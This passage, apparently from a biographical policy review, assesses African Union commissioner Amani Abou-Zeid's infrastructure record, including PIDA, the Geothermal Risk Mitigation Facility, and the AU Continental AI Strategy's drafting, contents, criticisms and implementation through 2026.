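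The Assembly adopted the second list on 7 February 2021, the day after the Executive Council re-elected Abou-Zeid. It contains 69 projects in energy, transport, water shared between countries, and digital infrastructure, to be carried out by 2030 at an estimated cost of $161 billion (Africa-EU Energy Partnership's *AU Assembly Adopts PIDA PAP II*). According to PIDA's summary, the AU chose them by an "integrated corridor approach", in which planners look at a whole route and what it could carry, such as a road, a power line and a fibre-optic cable, rather than judging each project in isolation.

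The average project on the list would cost about $2.3 billion. The Assembly adopted a financing strategy along with the list, but it is unclear how much of the $161 billion governments and lenders have since committed. Early project preparation was evidently one obstacle, since a year later the AU was still urging its members to spend more on it.

Abou-Zeid's department coordinated PIDA, and the programme's second project list was among the main plans completed in her first term. In her 2021 interview, she said PIDA's second phase should link air, land and sea routes to support the continental free trade area. The list's adoption is evidence that her department could get 55 governments to agree on priorities, but any credit for the infrastructure itself would have to be worked out project by project.

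### The Geothermal Risk Mitigation Facility

Geothermal power stations use underground steam or hot water to drive turbines. Surface surveys can suggest where a reservoir is, but only deep wells can confirm that it is hot and productive enough. If a well fails, the developer loses what it spent on drilling, so private lenders tend not to lend until a reservoir is confirmed. Governments and donors pay part of the cost of exploration in the hope that private investors will then finance the much more expensive power station.

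The Geothermal Risk Mitigation Facility gives grants towards surface studies and test wells in East Africa. The AU Commission set it up in 2012 with Germany's development ministry and an EU infrastructure trust fund, and it had an initial €50 million, according to ThinkGeoEnergy. Public and private developers apply in rounds and must raise the rest of the money themselves.

Abou-Zeid's official credits include $117 million in grants from the facility to 30 projects with a potential of 2,800 megawatts. Atef Marzouk, then acting head of her department's energy division, gave the same number of projects in December 2018 (Geothermal Resources Council (2018)). The amount is plausible, since the facility had awarded about $131 million by 2023, according to the Africa Energy Portal. But these are cumulative totals for a programme that began almost five years before she took office.

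Abou-Zeid cannot have been responsible for all of the $117 million, because the facility was awarding grants before she took office. Ibrahim had announced by February 2014 that it had awarded $22 million to five projects in Kenya and Ethiopia (Pinsent Masons (2014)). The third round was complete by the end of 2015, and the fourth opened in June 2016, according to Devex's *Geothermal Risk Mitigation Facility (GRMF)*. African Union slides, apparently dated 16 March 2017, Abou-Zeid's second day in office, show that 14 projects had already applied in the fourth round, for grants of up to about $50 million. If the $117 million covers only those four rounds, at least $67 million of it came from the first three, which finished before she took office, though the exact split is unclear.

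The 2,800 megawatts is an even weaker measure of achievement, because it is what the sites might produce if exploration succeeds and someone then builds the power stations. It would add about 1% to Africa's present generating capacity. It is unclear how much of it is in operation, but there are several signs of slow progress. The slides from March 2017 listed delays in the funded projects and developers' difficulty in raising their own share of the money. Later, a fund managed by the African Development Bank gave $10 million to the Tulu Moye project in Ethiopia, and The Guardian Nigeria's *Sustainable Energy Fund Africa provides $10 million grant to support Tulu Moye* noted that other private projects in the region had struggled to raise capital for drilling.

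In remarks published by the African Union in September 2023, Kazaura acknowledged that geothermal development had been too slow and attributed this to perceived risks, which the facility was meant to reduce. The AU has kept to that approach. The facility's eighth round of grants was open to applicants until 9 April 2025, less than a month after Abou-Zeid left office (ThinkGeoEnergy's *GRMF launches 8th application round for geothermal power projects in East Africa*).

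## Digital policy and artificial intelligence

Abou-Zeid, a commissioner for infrastructure, was responsible for artificial intelligence (AI) because her department's Information Society Division handled digital policy. The African Union files its AI strategy under the Infrastructure and Energy Department, along with its policies on data and children's online safety.

Other parts of the AU also worked on AI. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted a resolution on AI and robotics, and the development agency AUDA-NEPAD and a panel of technology experts published a report on AI. The AU adopted its continent-wide AI strategy in July 2024, eight months before Abou-Zeid left office.

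### The Digital Transformation Strategy

At a session of their specialised technical committee in Egypt in October 2019, the AU's communications ministers called for a Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa covering 2020 to 2030 (African Union, 2019). The Executive Council endorsed the strategy in 2020.

The AU Commission drafted this strategy with many partners, including the UN Economic Commission for Africa, the World Bank and the African Development Bank, according to the UN Office for South-South Cooperation's *The Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020-2030)*. It aims to create a digital single market, in which digital services could cross African borders much as goods are supposed to under the continental free trade area. Later policies that fill in parts of the plan include a framework for managing data, released in 2022, and the African Digital Compact, a common position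 on digital development that the AU adopted together with the AI strategy.

Halfway through the decade, CIO Africa's *Africa’s Digital Transformation Strategy At Midpoint*, a trade-press review, found measurable but uneven progress.

### From working group to adoption

The ministers who met in Egypt in 2019 also asked for a working group on AI. It was to study a common African position, a training programme and a think tank that would recommend projects. In November 2023, the ministers' committee approved a "conceptual framework" setting out the main elements of a strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework in February 2024 and told the Commission to speed up work on the strategy itself.

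The Commission held online consultations in April on the benefits and risks of AI, the skills and equipment Africa needed, and international cooperation. By May it had a full text, the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). The draft credits the Commission with coordinating the work and acknowledges technical and financial support from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The final version acknowledges only UNESCO's technical support, and the reason for the change is unclear.

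The draft names no individual contributors. The final text, the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), credits the "leadership and guidance" of Abou-Zeid, along with two of her officials: Kazaura, the department's director, and Waleed Hamdi, head of the Information Society Division. Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy officer, oversaw the coordination of the AU's technical team. The acknowledgment names more than 40 other contributors, including 11 members of the AU working group and staff from UNESCO, regional organisations and other AU departments.

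Abou-Zeid's own institution would naturally name her first in an acknowledgment, since she was the commissioner. The acknowledgment is evidence that she led the department that produced the strategy, but not that she wrote it. Amazouz worked more directly on the text, although it is unclear who drafted which parts.

More than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June 2024, and the ministers unanimously endorsed the strategy. The title of the African Union's press release, *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024), overstates this step, because the strategy still had to go to the Executive Council for adoption. The ministers also asked the AU to organise a continental AI summit.

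The AU changed the text between May and July. It made the reliability of information and the public's ability to judge it a separate action area, raising the number of areas from fourteen to fifteen. It also removed references to freedom of expression, ethnic minorities and human rights checks by start-ups from the summary, which still mentions human rights and gender equality. It is unclear who asked for these changes, or whether governments objected to the original wording.

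The Executive Council met in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July. In an interview on the second day, Abou-Zeid said the Council had approved the strategy "yesterday", which dates the approval to 18 July (CGTN, *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement*, 2024). She also announced the approval at a news briefing (Arthur-Mensah, *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*).

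### What the strategy proposes

The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: benefiting from AI, building capabilities, reducing risks, attracting investment, and cooperating within Africa and abroad. A later chapter adds governance as a sixth. The fifteen action areas divide these into more specific tasks, most of them for governments.

The AU gives priority to using AI in agriculture, health and education. Its examples include tools that identify crop diseases, help doctors read medical images or translate text into sign language for children with hearing difficulties. Many of these uses depend on data that African institutions haven't collected or don't share, and on computers that few African universities have. Africa had only 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023, according to the strategy. Data centres also need reliable electricity, and power cuts are common in most African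 countries.

In the action area on governance, the AU asks states to apply existing laws before writing new ones. Data protection, consumer protection and competition laws cover some uses of AI. Governments would then look for gaps, such as missing protections for people who work through online platforms or missing approval rules for medical AI. The AU also wants independent national bodies that can enforce standards and hear complaints, and public registers of the AI systems in use, showing who might be affected.

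The strategy is guidance for governments and does not bind them. Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for its domestication, the AU's word for turning a continental policy into national law or policy. A treaty would create legal duties for the states that ratify it, but ratification can be slow. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention, on cybersecurity and personal data, in 2014. Akana and King'ori point out in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy* that the convention did not get the 15 ratifications it needed to take effect until 2023. A strategy avoids that delay because it does not need ratification.

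### Safety and security

The strategy's safety section is mostly about security and misuse. It defines safe systems as ones that unauthorised people can't access and that don't leak data, with any breaches found and fixed quickly. It lists threats from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. These include fraud, cyberattacks, illegal surveillance, child sexual abuse images and synthetic media that could weaken trust in elections. AI also poses physical dangers if critical infrastructure or military systems come to depend on it.

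In one military example of a feedback loop, an AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, so one side raises its level of alert. The other side responds by doing the same, which makes the conflict more likely.

The AU Commission is supposed to hold an annual conference on AI safety and security in Africa and set up an expert group on AI's effects on peace and security. The strategy also calls for a centre of excellence to analyse risks to digital systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. Its governance chapter proposes a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build novel, large-scale AI systems. The board could be a strong check, but the strategy doesn't specify whether it could refuse permission or what legal authority it would have.

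The strategy covers extreme risks only briefly. One of its recommendations is that the Commission lead Africa's participation in global debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI", but it doesn't define those risks or propose a way to reduce them. It comes closest to addressing loss of control over AI when it summarizes the human rights commission's 2021 resolution, which called on states to maintain human control over the technology.

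### Abou-Zeid's own statements

In her foreword to the strategy, Abou-Zeid presented AI mainly as a means of development. She wrote that it could create jobs and industries, help preserve African culture and help solve problems in health care, farming, education and public services. She also mentioned "societal, ethical, security and legal challenges", and urged governments to bring the strategy into national policy faster.

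She put more emphasis on local conditions when she spoke to the ministers in June 2024. She said that "AI systems should be able to reflect our diversity, languages, culture, history" and the continent's geography. She wanted an African AI market that was both competitive and inclusive.

Her words are sometimes hard to separate from her department's. In the June speech she called AI a "driving force" for positive change, economic growth and social progress, in a sentence that closely follows one in the May draft. An earlier AU text, *The Draft Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020-2030)*, uses the same phrase about digital transformation in general. Officials may have written the speech from the strategy, as would be normal for a commissioner, so the speech is better evidence of the position she presented than of ideas she contributed.

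In August 2024, Hamdi read a speech for Abou-Zeid at a meeting on national AI policies. According to an African Union press release (2024), her speech listed "rights infringements and misuse" among the risks and again called for systems adapted to local languages and conditions. The meeting was probably the Africa Digital Policy Summit in Addis Ababa on 21 August, based on the event and date given in *AI for Good in Africa*, a keynote by AUDA-NEPAD head Bekele-Thomas (2024).

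Abou-Zeid made her last major appearance on the subject as commissioner at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the same week the Executive Council elected her successor. She called for investment in powerful computers and skilled people, and for data to flow freely with privacy protections. She warned that badly designed systems "can perpetuate existing inequalities" and described preserving African languages and traditions as a "crucial ethical issue" (African Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025)).

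That press release opens with a claim, not attributed to her, that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion, or 6% of Africa's GDP, by 2030. The two figures are inconsistent. The strategy puts the combined GDP of the free trade area, which is meant to include every AU member, at about $3.4 trillion, and $1.5 trillion is 44% of that. The strategy repeats both figures, although it also acknowledges that evidence on AI's economic impact in Africa is lacking.

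Abou-Zeid did not mention loss of control over AI or other extreme risks in the foreword, the two 2024 speeches or the Paris remarks, as published or quoted by the AU. These are only a few of her public statements, so they don't show whether she had a view on these risks.

At the June 2024 meeting, Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's communications minister and the chair of the ministers' committee, raised the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. She said that the world must consider "the unique needs and contexts of Africa" when it addresses this problem. She also argued for Africa's ability to develop its own technology. The AU's report of the meeting doesn't record any discussion of how to solve the technical problem.

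### Criticisms of the strategy

CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, published the most detailed criticism in *An In-Depth Analysis of the AU -AI Continental Strategy*. The centre welcomed the strategy overall but objected that the AU had too many documents on AI. AUDA-NEPAD already had a white paper and a roadmap, and CIPIT feared that governments would follow different parts of different texts or copy European rules.

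The AU had more than one text on AI after the Council adopted the strategy. AUDA-NEPAD's *Roadmap* (2025), on regulating and adopting AI, is dated February 2025, seven months later. Three people from AUDA-NEPAD had contributed to the strategy, so the two bodies were at least in contact. Overlap may matter less if the texts support each other. In the legal commentary *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) reads the strategy with the Malabo Convention and the data framework, as part of a wider set of continental rules and principles. Spiniello thinks the strategy can help African states coordinate their positions before the final stages of international negotiations. Governments don't all have to apply the strategy in the same way at home to use it for this purpose.

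CIPIT also argued that the drafting process had involved experts from across Africa but had not adequately considered the most vulnerable users. The AU's account of its consultations partly supports this criticism. The April 2024 sessions were held online, and only about 40% of Africans used the internet in 2023, according to the strategy. People in rural areas, whose inclusion is a repeated commitment in the strategy, would have found it especially hard to take part.

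A third objection, raised by CIPIT, was that outside support can let donors and companies set Africa's priorities. Under the strategy, AI development would rely mainly on investment from African governments and businesses, which partly addresses this concern. But the strategy also describes African private investment as insignificant and includes plans to raise money from development agencies and foreign companies. Dependence on outside support can begin as early as the drafting stage, which UNESCO supported, though this doesn't show that UNESCO dictated the content.

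Akana and King'ori were more concerned about differences between national laws. The strategy encourages companies and researchers to share data across borders, which becomes harder if each country has its own rules on privacy and security. They noted that only 15 of the AU's 55 members had ratified the Malabo Convention, the treaty meant to bring those rules closer together. It is unclear whether Abou-Zeid responded to either analysis.

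### Implementation by late 2026

The strategy's first phase, in 2025 and 2026, covers national strategies, fundraising, training and new institutions, including an advisory board. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects begin only in 2028. Much of the preparatory work was therefore due by the end of 2026, with most of the promised benefits due later.

The status of the five-year implementation plan is confusing. The July 2024 strategy required the Commission to develop one. By the end of August, the AU's press release described the strategy as already "complemented by" such a plan, with priorities that included national strategies, skills and laws against bias and misuse. An AU statement published by Future Media News (2025) the following April said the AU was supporting member states through the plan. In May 2026 an entry in the OECD's policy database, *Continental Artificial Intelligence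 Strategy* (2026), still listed 2025 to 2030 as the proposed implementation period. It is unclear how much money the AU has raised for the plan or how many of the plan's actions it has completed.

After Abou-Zeid left, the clearest activity was a series of meetings. Her successor, Mataboge, attended the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025, weeks after taking office (ENA's *African Union Champions AI for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation* (2025)). In May the Commission held a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa with the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies, a research organisation. The dialogue covered the development and regulation of AI, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), and participants came from more than 40 African countries, according to PIDA. Its purpose was close to that of the safety conference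 in the strategy, but it is unclear whether the AU has held that conference or set up the expert group.

Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal already had national AI strategies when the AU adopted its continental one, so those six can't be results of it. Akana and King'ori later added Nigeria to the list.

Other governments have continued the work since then, though some are behind the AU's timetable. In late November 2026, a month before the end of the first phase, Gabon was still finalising its strategy for 2026 to 2030 after officials and development partners had reviewed a draft (Whitehead (2026), in *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*).
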